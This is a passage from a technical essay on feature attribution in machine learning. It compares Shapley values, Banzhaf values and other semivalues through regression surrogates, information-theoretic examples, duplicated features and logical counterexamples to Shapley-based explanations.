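In the best fit, no change to b₀ can reduce the squared error, so the errors average zero over all subsets. Changing bᵢ affects only the predictions for subsets that contain feature i, so the errors must also average zero over those subsets, and therefore over the subsets without i. The surrogate and v thus have the same average over the subsets with i, and the same average over the subsets without it. For v, the difference between the two averages is the Banzhaf value of feature i. For the surrogate, the difference is bᵢ, because every other feature appears in half of the subsets in each group and cancels out, so bᵢ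 equals the Banzhaf value.

Hammer and Holzman also give a formula for products. The best additive fit to a product of t features has a slope of 1/2ᵗ⁻¹ for each of them and an intercept of −(t − 1)/2ᵗ. In the four-feature model with a baseline of zeros, this turns 1.2 x₂x₃x₄ into −0.3 + 0.3x₂ + 0.3x₃ + 0.3x₄. Feature 1 enters the model additively and keeps its 0.35, so the whole surrogate is

u = −0.3 + 0.35x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.3x₃ + 0.3x₄

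Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Banzhaf*, prove the same result with a regression table. The table has a row for every subset and a column for every feature, with +1/2 where the subset contains the feature and −1/2 where it doesn't. Any two columns have the same sign in half of the rows and opposite signs in the rest, so their products, 1/4 and −1/4, sum to zero. The columns are therefore orthogonal, and least squares can find each slope separately. The slope of feature i is the average of v over subsets that contain i minus its average over subsets that don't.

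Columns of ones and zeros give the same slopes as long as the surrogate has an intercept, even though the columns are not orthogonal. Without an intercept, the slopes in the four-feature example fall to 0.23 for feature 1 and 0.18 for each of the others, and are no longer Banzhaf values.

Liu, Witter and colleagues use their regression to estimate Banzhaf values from a sample of subsets, and they present it as the first regression that is exact for every value function v. They describe the 1992 result as limited to value functions that equal only 0 or 1 and never fall as features are added. That limit applies to a corollary about voting, but the theorem behind the corollary covers any v.

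The formula for the slopes is older than either paper. Hammer and Holzman trace a version of it to a 1961 article on switching circuits by R. P. Coleman (not the sociologist), four years before Banzhaf wrote about voting. Statisticians call the same quantity a main effect. In a full factorial experiment, a researcher tries every combination of several treatments, such as fertilizer, irrigation and pesticide. The main effect of fertilizer is the average yield with it minus the average yield without it. In Fourier analysis of functions with yes-or-no inputs, one writes v as a weighted sum of products of variables equal to +1 or −1, and the coefficient of a single variable is half its Banzhaf value.

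### The regression behind the Shapley value

Shapley values solve a different regression, which Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, set out in full. The surrogate must be exactly right when no features are known and when all of them are. Subject to those two constraints, it minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors over the remaining subsets. A subset of s features has the weight

μ(s) = (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

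where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. These weights apply to the surrogate's errors, so they differ from the weights on marginal contributions in the definition of the Shapley value. They favor very small and very large subsets. With 11 features, subsets of size 1 or 10 carry 38% of the total weight, although they make up only about 1% of the subsets between the two extremes.

The result goes back to *Extremal Principle Solutions of Games in Characteristic Function Form* (Charnes, Golany and colleagues, 1988). Lundberg and Lee derived it independently while working on SHAP and noticed the parallel in econometrics as they prepared their paper. Their estimation method, Kernel SHAP, solves this regression on a sample of subsets, and newer methods such as *SIM-Shapley* (2025) start from the same formula.

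To see what the weights do, move a small amount from feature j's score to feature i's. The total doesn't change, so both constraints still hold, and only the predictions for subsets with exactly one of the two features change. In the best fit no such transfer reduces the error. This requires that

bᵢ − bⱼ = the average of v(T, i) − v(T, j) over all sets T of the other features, with weight μ(size of T + 1)

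These differences, together with the fixed total, determine every score. For features 1 and 2 in the example, the difference v(T, 1) − v(T, 2) is 0.35 when T is empty, {3} or {4}, and −0.85 when T is {3, 4}. Kernel SHAP weights these four sets in the proportions 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, which gives an average of −0.05, the difference between the Shapley values (0.35 − 0.4). Equal weights give an average of +0.05, the difference between the Banzhaf values (0.35 − 0.3).

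Equal weights with the two exact constraints give the Banzhaf values plus the same constant for every feature, not the Shapley values. In the example, the Banzhaf values add up to 1.25 and the constraints require 1.55, so each of the four scores rises by 0.075, to 0.425 for feature 1 and 0.375 for the others. Hammer and Holzman call this the best "faithful" approximation, meaning only that it is exact with no features and with all of them. They also point out a serious flaw, which is that a feature the model ignores still gets a nonzero score. If the example had a fifth feature like this, it would get an equal share of the missing 0.3 and score 0.06.

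Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) prove in *Faith-Shap* that Kernel SHAP's weighting by subset size is the only one whose surrogate matches the model exactly on the empty and full feature sets and gives a score of zero to any feature the model ignores.

### How well the scores predict in the four-feature example

The table below compares several surrogates over the 16 subsets. The last column gives each surrogate's prediction for the complete input, for which the model outputs 1.55.

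| Surrogate | Intercept | Slope of feature 1 | Slope of features 2, 3 and 4 | Mean squared error | Complete input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf values, best intercept | −0.3 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| Shapley values, best intercept | −0.45 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.0975 | 1.10 |
| Banzhaf values, no intercept | 0 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 1.25 |
| The average of v for every subset | 0.325 | 0 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.325 |
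| Equal weights, exact at both ends | 0 | 0.425 | 0.375 | 0.298 | 1.55 |
| Shapley values, no intercept | 0 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 1.55 |

With the best intercept for each, using Shapley values instead of Banzhaf values as slopes raises the error here only from 0.09 to 0.0975. Because the columns of the regression table are orthogonal, the increase is always a quarter of the summed squared differences between the two sets of scores, in this case 3 × 0.1² / 4. When the two sets are similar, they therefore predict about equally well on random subsets.

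The intercept matters much more. People normally read Shapley values by starting from v(no features), which is 0 here, and adding the scores. This gives an error of 0.30, which is worse than predicting 0.325 every time. The predictions go wrong mainly when two of features 2, 3 and 4 are known. Adding the scores then gives 0.8 for the product, which is still zero. Nearly all of the extra error comes from requiring the surrogate to be exact for no features and for all features, rather than from Kernel SHAP's weights, since the best surrogate that meets those constraints still has an error of 0.298.

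On the complete input, however, the Shapley values are more accurate. They reproduce 1.55 exactly, while the best-fitting Banzhaf surrogate predicts 0.95. The surrogate also predicts −0.3 when no features are known, although v is never negative. The applicant asked about the complete input, but it is only one of the 16 subsets that the surrogate's fit weights equally.

### Other distributions of subsets

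Equal weights correspond to tossing a fair coin for each feature. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, extend the result to biased coins, drawing on earlier work by Ding and colleagues. Each feature i is known with its own probability pᵢ, independently of the others, and each subset's squared error counts in proportion to the probability of drawing that subset. Let xᵢ be 1 if feature i is known and 0 otherwise. The columns xᵢ − pᵢ are then orthogonal under these weights, and the best slope is

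bᵢ = covariance of xᵢ and v / [pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

If all the probabilities equal p, this slope is the binomial semivalue e(p). Each binomial semivalue therefore gives the best slopes for subsets drawn with its own p.

The Shapley value is the average of e(p) over all p, so it averages the slopes of many separate fits. The best single fit when every subset size is equally likely has different slopes. With a free intercept, they average e(p) with weight 6p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2. In the example, these slopes are 0.36 for features 2, 3 and 4, between the Banzhaf value of 0.3 and the Shapley value of 0.4.

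The next table shows the mean squared error in the example under four distributions, with the best intercept for each. Feature 1 has a slope of 0.35 throughout.

| How the subsets arise | Best slope of features 2, 3 and 4 | Error with the best slopes | Error with Banzhaf slopes | Error with Shapley slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature known with probability 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.042 |
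| Each feature known with probability 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.0975 |
| Each feature known with probability 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.029 | 0.151 | 0.118 |
| Every subset size equally likely | 0.36 | 0.108 | 0.1125 | 0.11 |

When most features are known (p above about 0.54), Shapley's slopes predict better than Banzhaf's. But at p = 0.9 neither rule comes close to the best slopes, so an analyst who expects to lose about a tenth of the features would do better with e(0.9) than with either.

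*Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of explanation methods, includes another weighting, which counts only the complete input and the n subsets with one feature missing. The surrogate has n + 1 parameters to fit n + 1 values, so it fits them exactly, and its slopes are the leave-one-out scores. In the example, features 2, 3 and 4 then score 1.2 each, and the intercept is −2.4. The surrogate's mean squared error is zero on those five subsets but 1.26 over all 16. LIME, a popular explanation method, also fits an additive surrogate, but Lundberg and Lee note that its weights are chosen heuristically and that its scores don't in general match the Shapley values.

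The 1992 theorem therefore settles the choice in favor of the Banzhaf value only for someone who cares about subsets chosen by flipping a fair coin for each feature. This counts all subsets equally, but most subsets contain about half the features. With 100 features, about 96% of subsets contain between 40 and 60. A bank that wants to know what would happen if it stopped collecting two or three of its hundred variables has no use for a surrogate fitted mainly to inputs with about half the data missing. The theorem is much more relevant to someone who tests a model by hiding a random half of each input. Few people need what Shapley's regression targets, which is exact predictions with no features and with all of them, and special accuracy on subsets one feature away from those extremes.

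### Surrogates with terms for pairs

All of these surrogates give a feature the same effect regardless of which other features are known. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (Patel, Strobel and Zick, 2020) shows how much this can leave out, using a small decision tree that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. One person in the data is married, has an education level of 13 and reports a capital gain of $6,021. The baseline is an unmarried person with an education level of 10 and no capital gain.

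| Education known? | Marital status known? | Prediction without the capital gain | Prediction with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Yes | No | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| No | Yes | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The capital gain has no effect until the model also knows that the person is married, and then it adds 0.68 or 0.33. Its Banzhaf value is the average of the four effects, about 0.25, which differs from the actual effect in every row. Text can produce sharper conflicts. Patel and colleagues found that in one film review, "not" and "bad" each had a negative influence on a classifier's output, but the pair had a strong positive influence.

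A quadratic surrogate adds a term for each pair of features, and surrogates of higher degree add terms for larger groups. Patel and colleagues measure the interaction of a group of k features by the group's coefficient in the surrogate of degree k that fits best when all subsets have equal weight. This coefficient is the Banzhaf interaction index. For a pair, it is the effect of adding both features minus their two separate effects, averaged over all subsets of the others. For marital status and capital gain in the tree, it is the average of 0.68 and 0.33, or about 0.5.

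In the four-feature example, the best quadratic surrogate under equal weights is

u = 0.15 + 0.35x₁ − 0.3(x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + 0.6(x₂x₃ + x₂x₄ + x₃x₄)

The quadratic fit cuts the mean squared error from 0.09 to 0.0225 and predicts 1.40 for the complete input. But the single-feature slopes of features 2, 3 and 4 change from 0.3 to −0.3, although none of these features ever lowers the output. Hammer and Holzman use the same kind of product to show that quadratic fits can have negative slopes for features whose effects are never negative. The negative slopes here only correct for pair terms that are too large when two of the three features are known, so reading them as the features' importance gives the wrong sign.

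Tsai and colleagues extend Shapley's regression in the same way, keeping Kernel SHAP's weights and its two exact constraints. They call the resulting scores Faith-Shap, and the equal-weight version Faith-Banzhaf. In the four-feature example, Faith-Shap's quadratic surrogate has slopes of −0.2 for features 2, 3 and 4 and 0.6 for each pair of them. It matches the model exactly on the empty and full subsets, and its error over the 16 subsets is 0.03. Requiring those exact matches adds much less error once the surrogate has pair terms, with the gap between the two approaches shrinking from 0.21 to 0.0075.

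Pair terms can also reveal effects that cancel in single-feature scores. Tsai and colleagues describe 11 workers who each add one unit of output, as long as at least two are present, while each pair reduces output by 0.2 units through poor cooperation. With all 11 present, the gains and losses cancel and the output is zero. Every worker's Shapley value is therefore zero, and the Banzhaf value is only about 0.01. Faith-Shap with pair terms gives each worker 0.95 and each pair −0.19, close to the 1 and −0.2 that define the example. However, pair terms make the explanation longer. Eleven workers form 55 pairs, and 100 features would form 4,950.

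## What the scores say when features overlap or interact

Pair terms can show how features combine, but most people who use attribution methods see only one score per feature, so those scores must also reflect any overlap or interaction between features. This is easiest to see when v measures information.

### Information in bits

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If one answer has a probability of 90%, learning the answer gives only about 0.47 bits on average. Kroupa, Vannucci and Votroubek (2022), in *Values of Games for Information Decomposition*, give the standard formula for features X and an output Y:

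I(X; Y) = sum, over all values x and y, of p(x, y) × log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Here p(x, y) is the probability that x and y occur together. The result is never negative, and it is zero only if the features and the output are independent.

Let v(S) be the mutual information between the features in S and the output. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) arrive at this value function in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* through SAGE, a method that scores features by how much they improve a model's predictions over a whole dataset. The improvement in log loss, a standard measure of prediction error, equals the mutual information if the model is the best possible classifier and unknown features are averaged out by conditional expectation. *Explaining by Removing* gives a similar result for information about the model's own output, which holds even if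 the model is a poor one. In practice SAGE fills in unknown features from the marginal distribution, so its scores depend more on how the model uses the features and less on the information they contain.

With this v, a feature's marginal contribution is the number of bits it adds for someone who already knows S. The features' Shapley values add up to the total information, but their Banzhaf values may not.

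### Copies and parity

Shapley and Banzhaf values can differ widely, as two extreme cases show. In the first, k features are all copies of one fair coin toss, and the output is the result of that toss. Whichever feature is added first supplies the whole bit of information, and the rest add nothing.

In the second case, the features are k separate tosses and the output is their parity, whether the number of heads is odd or even. Until every toss is known, odd and even are equally likely. The first k − 1 features therefore add no information, and the last one adds the whole bit.

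A copy contributes only if none of the other k − 1 features is known. The probability of this is 1/k with Shapley's random order and 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ with Banzhaf's method, where a coin toss decides whether each feature is known. In the parity case, a feature contributes only if all the others are known, which has the same two probabilities. Each method therefore gives a copy the same score, in bits, as a feature in the parity case.

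| Number of features, k | Each Shapley value | Each Banzhaf value | Sum of the Banzhaf values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.000002 | 0.00004 |

Shapley and Banzhaf values are the same for the copies as for the tosses in the parity, because both rules give the same weight to knowing none of the other features as to knowing all of them. But an analyst should treat the two cases very differently. Nine of ten copies can be dropped without losing any information, whereas dropping one of ten tosses from the parity makes the other nine useless for predicting the output. A binomial semivalue with p other than 1/2 gives different scores in the two cases. With k features, a copy scores (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ and a toss in the parity scores pᵏ⁻¹. For ten features and p = 0.9, these scores are about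 0.000000001 and 0.39.

Shapley scores are also 0.1 bits each when ten unrelated features each add 0.1 bits regardless of what else is known. The Banzhaf scores are then 0.1 bits each too, so they total 1 bit, whereas they total only 0.02 bits for ten copies or a parity of ten. A gap between the Banzhaf total and v(all features) is therefore a sign of overlap or interaction. Shapley scores can't provide this sign because they always add up to v(all features). The lack of a gap doesn't show that features contribute independently, because the Banzhaf scores for two copies also add up to 1 bit.

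### When a near-zero score is right

The tiny Banzhaf score can be the right measure for someone deciding whether to obtain one more feature. Suppose ten measurements all record the same fact, and a clinic considering one of them already has each of the other nine with independent probability 1/2. The chance that it has none of the nine is 1/512, so it will almost certainly learn nothing from the additional measurement. Similarly, someone who knows about half of the tosses almost never learns anything about their parity from one more.

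Features with small scores can still matter. Ten copies of a feature can determine the output completely even though each has a Banzhaf value of only 0.002. If ten columns in a bank's data each reveal an applicant's sex and the model's decisions depend on sex, an auditor who sees ten scores near zero could wrongly clear the model.

Suppose an eleventh feature supplies 0.01 bits of information about a separate part of the output. It scores 0.01 under both rules. Shapley's rule ranks it below the other ten features, which score 0.1 each under that rule, while Banzhaf's rule ranks it above them. Which ranking is more useful depends on the task.

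| Task | With ten copies | With a parity of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only one feature | Keep a copy, as Shapley's ranking suggests | Keep the eleventh, as Banzhaf's ranking suggests |
| Delete only one feature | Delete a copy, as Banzhaf's ranking suggests | Delete the eleventh, as Shapley's ranking suggests |

Each rule is right in two of the four situations. Their rankings are the same for copies and for parity, but the best choice differs between those two situations.

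Treating the ten features as a single feature removes the problem, because the group scores 1 bit under both rules. But the analyst has to know which features to group. Copies are easy to find because they are perfectly correlated. The tosses in a parity are harder to find, since they are independent of each other and even nine of them together are independent of the output.

### How each rule divides an interaction

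The factors 1/k and 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ apply to interactions in general. The Harsanyi dividend of a set T is the part of v(T) that no smaller set inside T accounts for:

d(T) = v(T) − the sum of d(R) over all smaller sets R inside T

For the parity, the only nonzero dividend is the 1 bit for the full set of tosses. In the earlier four-feature example, the dividends are 0.35 for feature 1 alone and 1.2 for features 2, 3 and 4 together.

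Adding up the dividends of all the sets inside S gives back v(S). When feature i joins S, v therefore changes by the dividends of the sets that contain i and whose other members are already in S. A feature's score is the average of these changes, so each dividend counts in proportion to the probability that the other members are known. For a set of t features, that leaves t − 1 others, and the weight of the dividend in each member's score is:

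- Shapley value: 1/t, because feature i is equally likely to come at any position among the t members
- Banzhaf value: 1/2ᵗ⁻¹
- Binomial semivalue: pᵗ⁻¹

Marichal and Mathonet derive a more general form of the binomial weight, in which each feature has its own probability. Averaging pᵗ⁻¹ over all p from 0 to 1 gives Shapley's 1/t. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe the Shapley value as sharing each dividend equally among the members of its set. Banzhaf's rule also gives the members equal amounts, but when the set has more than two members, those amounts add up to less than the dividend.

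The same weights appear in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025), which bases its scores on logic instead of average outputs. The method uses sets of features that are just large enough to change a prediction. A set of t features adds to each member's score in proportion to 1/t for the Shapley value or 1/2ᵗ⁻¹ for the Banzhaf index.

The Shapley and Banzhaf weights are equal for sets of one or two features, so the two values can differ only through interactions of three or more. For a set of three, the weights are 1/3 and 1/4, a difference of only a twelfth of the dividend. For a set of ten, the Shapley weight is about 51 times the Banzhaf weight.

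These are interactions in v, and v can have them even when the model has none. If a model reads one of five identical columns and ignores the rest, v under the conditional expectation still depends on whether any of the five is known. In the example with copies, every single feature has a dividend of 1 bit, every pair −1, every set of three 1, and so on with alternating signs. With five copies, each feature belongs to 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 sets of sizes one to five, which gives

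Shapley value = 1 − 4/2 + 6/3 − 4/4 + 1/5 = 0.2

Banzhaf value = 1 − 4/2 + 6/4 − 4/8 + 1/16 = 0.0625

Information theorists would call the copies redundant and the parity synergistic. For two features, they divide the mutual information into what both features supply (redundant), what only one supplies (unique), and what only the combination supplies (synergistic). A feature's Shapley or Banzhaf value is then its unique information plus half of the redundant information and half of the synergistic information, so a reader can't tell from the score alone which kind it contains.

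Ay, Polani and Virgo (2019), in *Information Decomposition Based on Cooperative Game Theory*, explain that this division is hard to extend to three or more features because no measure can satisfy all the axioms researchers want. Instead of measuring redundancy, they use an extension of the Shapley value to credit each set of features with what it adds beyond its subsets. Their method assigns the whole bit of a parity to the full set of tosses, but gives k copies 1/k bits each as single features. This separates the two cases, but it takes a lot of computation because the players in the new game are sets of features. Kroupa and colleagues count 168 possible coalitions for four features and 7,828,354 for six.

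### Adding copies of a feature

Datasets often contain near-duplicates, such as a customer's email address and phone number. Han and colleagues studied duplication because it could enable fraud in data markets, where several sellers supply data to train a model and share the buyer's payment. A dishonest seller could copy its data and register under several names. A copy adds nothing if the original or another copy is already present, but each name receives its own score.

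Han and colleagues assume diminishing returns, so a seller's data add less the more data others have supplied. They prove that, under this assumption, the dishonest seller's total Shapley value never falls as the seller adds names, and that it approaches the value of the seller's data on their own. The seller's total Banzhaf value stays the same when the second name is added, then falls towards zero as more are added.

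In their example with three sellers, one seller's data add 3 when no other seller takes part, 2 on average when one other does, and 1 when both do. The table below shows how that seller's total scores change. The first two columns are theirs, and the rest follow from their formulas.

| Number of names | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total Shapley value | 2 | 2.33 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.82 |
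| Total Banzhaf value | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.04 |

The binomial semivalue e(p) explains both patterns. With m names, each one contributes only if the other m − 1 are absent, so the total becomes

m(1 − p)ᵐ⁻¹ × e(p)

At p = 1/2, the factor in front is m/2ᵐ⁻¹, which is 1 for one or two names and shrinks as more are added. The Shapley total is the average of the whole expression over p. As m grows, the factor gives more weight to values of p near 0, where few other sellers take part. No semivalue defined for games of every size keeps the total constant for every m, because that would require p = 0.5 for two names and p ≈ 0.42 for three.

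The experiments used forest cover data and two image collections, with v as the trained model's accuracy. In every setting, the dishonest seller's share of total payments rose under Shapley's rule as the seller added names, while Banzhaf's rule was robust to this tactic. Average contributions also fell as more sellers took part, which matches the theory's assumption.

This is a strong argument for using Banzhaf's rule in a data market, because a seller gains nothing by cheating. The argument is weaker for explanations. It is useful that one accidental duplicate leaves the total unchanged, but with ten copies the total falls to 2% of its original value, even though the model depends on the information as much as before. A rule that increases the total with every copy overstates that dependence.

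When features don't have diminishing returns, duplicating one can also lower its total Shapley value. If a model outputs the parity of three coin tosses, copying one toss reduces that toss's Shapley value, summed over the original and the copy, from 0.33 to 0.17 bits, while its total Banzhaf value stays at 0.25 bits.

A duplicate also changes the scores of the other features. Seiler, Mase and Owen (2021), in *What makes you unique?*, measure how much each variable helps to identify a person in a dataset. Their v(S), in bits, is the number of times that knowing S halves the group of people who match. With two variables, A and B, the score of B is the average of the bits it supplies alone and the bits it adds to A. Seiler and colleagues show that a copy of A changes the Shapley weights on these two amounts from 1/2 each to 1/3 and 2/3. The corresponding Banzhaf weights are 1/4 and 3/4.

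Suppose features A and B each supply 1 bit alone, but only half a bit once the other is known. Each scores 0.75 under both rules. If a copy of A is added as a third feature, B's score falls to 0.67 under Shapley's rule and 0.63 under Banzhaf's. A and its copy together still score 0.75 under Banzhaf's rule, but B loses more than it does under Shapley's.

Seiler and colleagues also consider a column that uniquely identifies each person, such as a customer number. Once this column is known, no other feature adds information. Including it halves every other feature's Banzhaf score, so their ranking stays the same. Shapley scores fall most for features that help mainly when many others are known, so the ranking can change.

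### Interactions that no semivalue detects

Some interactions don't change either set of scores. *What Semivalues Cannot See* (Fried, 2026) examines what someone could learn from all the semivalues together. The weight a semivalue gives a dividend depends only on the number of features in the dividend's set. Someone who knew every semivalue could therefore work out, for each feature and each t, only the total of the dividends from sets of t features that include it, and not which other features are in those sets.

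Fried's main example has four features, a, b, c and d. The pairs {a, b} and {c, d} have dividends of 1, {a, c} and {b, d} have dividends of −1, and every other dividend is zero. This is the value function of the model f = (a − d)(b − c) at the input (1, 1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros. Each feature belongs to one pair with a dividend of 1 and one with a dividend of −1, so every semivalue, including the leave-one-out score, is zero for all four features, although v equals 1 or −1 for four of the six pairs.

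Three features that interact only in pairs cannot all score zero. For each feature to score zero, the dividends of the two pairs it belongs to must cancel. If the pair {1, 2} has a dividend of 1, then {1, 3} and {2, 3} must both have −1 for features 1 and 2 to score zero, but the dividends of feature 3's pairs then add up to −2. The cancellation needs a closed loop of pairs whose dividends alternate in sign, and the shortest such loop has four features.

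Fried proves that a v with no visible part must sometimes fall as features become known. Mutual information never falls, so it can't be entirely invisible, but it can include an invisible part that doesn't affect any score. Suppose a, b, c and d are fair coin tosses. One output shows whether a matches b and whether c matches d. Another shows whether a matches c and whether b matches d. Both outputs contain 2 bits, and each toss has a Shapley value and a Banzhaf value of 0.5 bits for either output. Removing a and b, however, leaves 1 bit of information about the first output and none about the second.

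Changing how coalitions are weighted by size cannot correct this, but scoring pairs of features can. Fried shows that averaged interaction scores for single features and pairs determine v completely when there are at most five features. More generally, scores for sets of up to d features determine v when there are at most 2d + 1 features, so ten features require sets of up to five.

With ten features, v has 1,023 independent numbers, of which all the semivalues together determine 91. This count allows for every possible v, but real models may follow simpler patterns. Fried checked all 7,579 voting rules for five voters in which an extra yes vote never defeats a proposal. About a third (2,524) had the same scores under every semivalue as at least one other rule. None of these were among the 3,285 rules that pass a proposal when a weighted sum of votes reaches a threshold. Compared with a model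 that depends on many specific combinations of features, one that works like a simple points system may therefore be much less likely to share all its scores with a different model.

Fried expects semivalues to miss a great deal in feature attribution, but tested only textbook games and random ones. The visible share of v was at least 90% for most of the textbook games and about 9% for random games with ten players. The share for random games rose to 64% when Fried measured it on the dividends instead of v, so these percentages give little indication of how much the scores miss in a trained model.

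## Constructed cases with a known right answer

Nobody knows in advance what score each feature of a trained model should get. Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang, Olivier Létoffé and their co-authors therefore build classifiers so small that one can work out logically which features a prediction depends on, then check whether the scores agree.

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) tested the SHAP software by comparing its rankings with those of exact Shapley values on 3,200 inputs from six datasets. The rankings matched completely for only 113 inputs. They also found that the exact scores could contradict logic. Better software could make the rankings match, but it would not remove these contradictions.

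### Features that logic counts as relevant

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction while the others stay fixed. Minimal means that if any feature is removed from the set, the remaining ones no longer guarantee the prediction or, in the contrastive case, changing them can no longer alter it.

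Suppose an applicant passes all three checks at the lenient bank, which requires any two. Each pair of checks is an abductive explanation, because passing both guarantees approval. Each pair is also a contrastive explanation, because failing both would lead to rejection. At the strict bank, the only abductive explanation contains all three checks, and each check alone is a contrastive explanation.

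A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, which is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. Equivalently, it belongs to at least one contrastive explanation, which is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to overturn the prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that a feature should score zero if and only if it is irrelevant.

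### A classifier that defeats both rules

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, give a classifier with four yes-or-no features that breaks both requirements. It returns 1 for six of the 16 possible inputs:

| x₁, x₂ | x₃, x₄ = 0, 0 | x₃, x₄ = 0, 1 | x₃, x₄ = 1, 0 | x₃, x₄ = 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
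| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (0, 0, 1, 1), at the right end of the top row, where the output is 0. Fixing x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0 guarantees this output, since the whole top row is 0. Fixing x₂ = 0 and x₄ = 1 also guarantees it. These are the only two abductive explanations, so features 1, 2 and 4 are relevant and feature 3 is irrelevant. The contrastive explanations are feature 2 alone, which when changed gives (0, 1, 1, 1), and features 1 and 4 together, which when changed give (1, 0, 1, 0).

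The scores use v(S), the average output over all inputs that match (0, 0, 1, 1) on the features in S, with every input equally likely. This makes the features independent, so the marginal and conditional expectations are equal.

| Known among features 1 and 2 | Neither 3 nor 4 known | Only 3 known | Only 4 known | Both 3 and 4 known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Only 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
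| Only 2 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feature 3 raises v by 0.125 in four of its eight contexts, by 0.25 in one, and not at all in the other three. Its contribution-by-size curve is 0.125, 0.125, 0.083, 0. Its Shapley value, the average of these four values, is 0.083, and its Banzhaf value, the average contribution over all eight contexts, is 0.094.

Feature 4 raises v by 0.125 or 0.25 when feature 1 is known and feature 2 is not, and lowers it by the same amounts when feature 2 is known and feature 1 is not. The increases and decreases cancel at each coalition size, so feature 4's curve is zero at every point.

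| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shapley value | −0.125 | −0.333 | 0.083 | 0 |
| Banzhaf value | −0.125 | −0.313 | 0.094 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Switching to Banzhaf's weights doesn't fix the problem, and makes the irrelevant feature's score slightly larger. No other semivalue can fix it, because every semivalue gives feature 4 a score of zero. Feature 3 scores zero only if the semivalue puts all its weight on the complete context, which makes it the leave-one-out score. Leave-one-out gives zero to every irrelevant feature in any classifier, since changing an irrelevant feature alone never changes the prediction. But it also gives zero to feature 1, which affects the output only if at least one other feature changes too.

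Smaller examples give the same result. One of Huang and Marques-Silva's first classifiers returns x₂ when x₁ is 1 and x₃ when x₁ is 0. At the input (1, 0, 1), feature 3 is irrelevant, but its Shapley and Banzhaf values are both 1/8. At (1, 1, 1), feature 1 is relevant, but its average contribution is zero at every coalition size, so both values are zero.

A feature with a Shapley value of zero sometimes has a small nonzero Banzhaf value. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) tabulates every marginal contribution for a decision tree with three features, of which only the first is relevant. The Shapley values are 0, 0.083 and −0.5. Applying Banzhaf's weights to the same contributions gives −0.021, 0.063 and −0.521, so the only relevant feature still has the smallest score in absolute value.

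The *Refutation* paper proves that classifiers with these faults exist for any number of features above two or three, so the faults aren't limited to tiny examples. The proof doesn't show how often they occur in models trained on real data.

### The case against the usual value function

In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) conclude that the fault lies in the value function, not in Shapley's weights. Their simplest demonstration is a model with two yes-or-no features, x₁ and x₂. The model returns 1 when x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it returns 1 − 6α if x₂ = 0 and 1 + 2α if x₂ = 1, where α is any nonzero number.

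At the input (1, 1), feature 1 guarantees the output on its own, and feature 2 is irrelevant. The average outputs are

v(none) = 1 − α, v(1) = 1, v(2) = 1 + α, v(1, 2) = 1

Feature 1 therefore adds α when it comes first and −α when it comes second, so its score is zero. Feature 2 adds 2α when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its score is α. With two features, the Shapley and Banzhaf values are equal, so both give all the credit to the wrong feature. Whoever builds the model can make that credit as large as they like by choosing α, without changing which features are relevant. The average depends on how much the output changes on other inputs, whereas logical relevance depends only on whether it changes.

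A binomial semivalue gives feature 1 a score of (1 − 2p)α and feature 2 a score of 2(1 − p)α. Feature 1's score is larger in absolute value only when p is above 3/4, so a weighting that concentrates on nearly complete inputs can help in this model. It wouldn't help in the four-feature classifier, where feature 4 scores zero for every p.

One objection to the early examples was that they treat class labels as numbers. The three-feature tree, for instance, sorts cases into classes 0, 1, 4 and 7. Renaming class 7 as class 2 changes the average outputs, and hence the scores, although the tree sorts every case as before. Marques-Silva and colleagues answer with a model whose inputs and outputs take values from a continuous range, though its output jumps at certain thresholds, as a decision tree's does. At (1, 1), the less important of its two features again gets the higher score, 0.5 against 0.

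### Scoring whether features suffice

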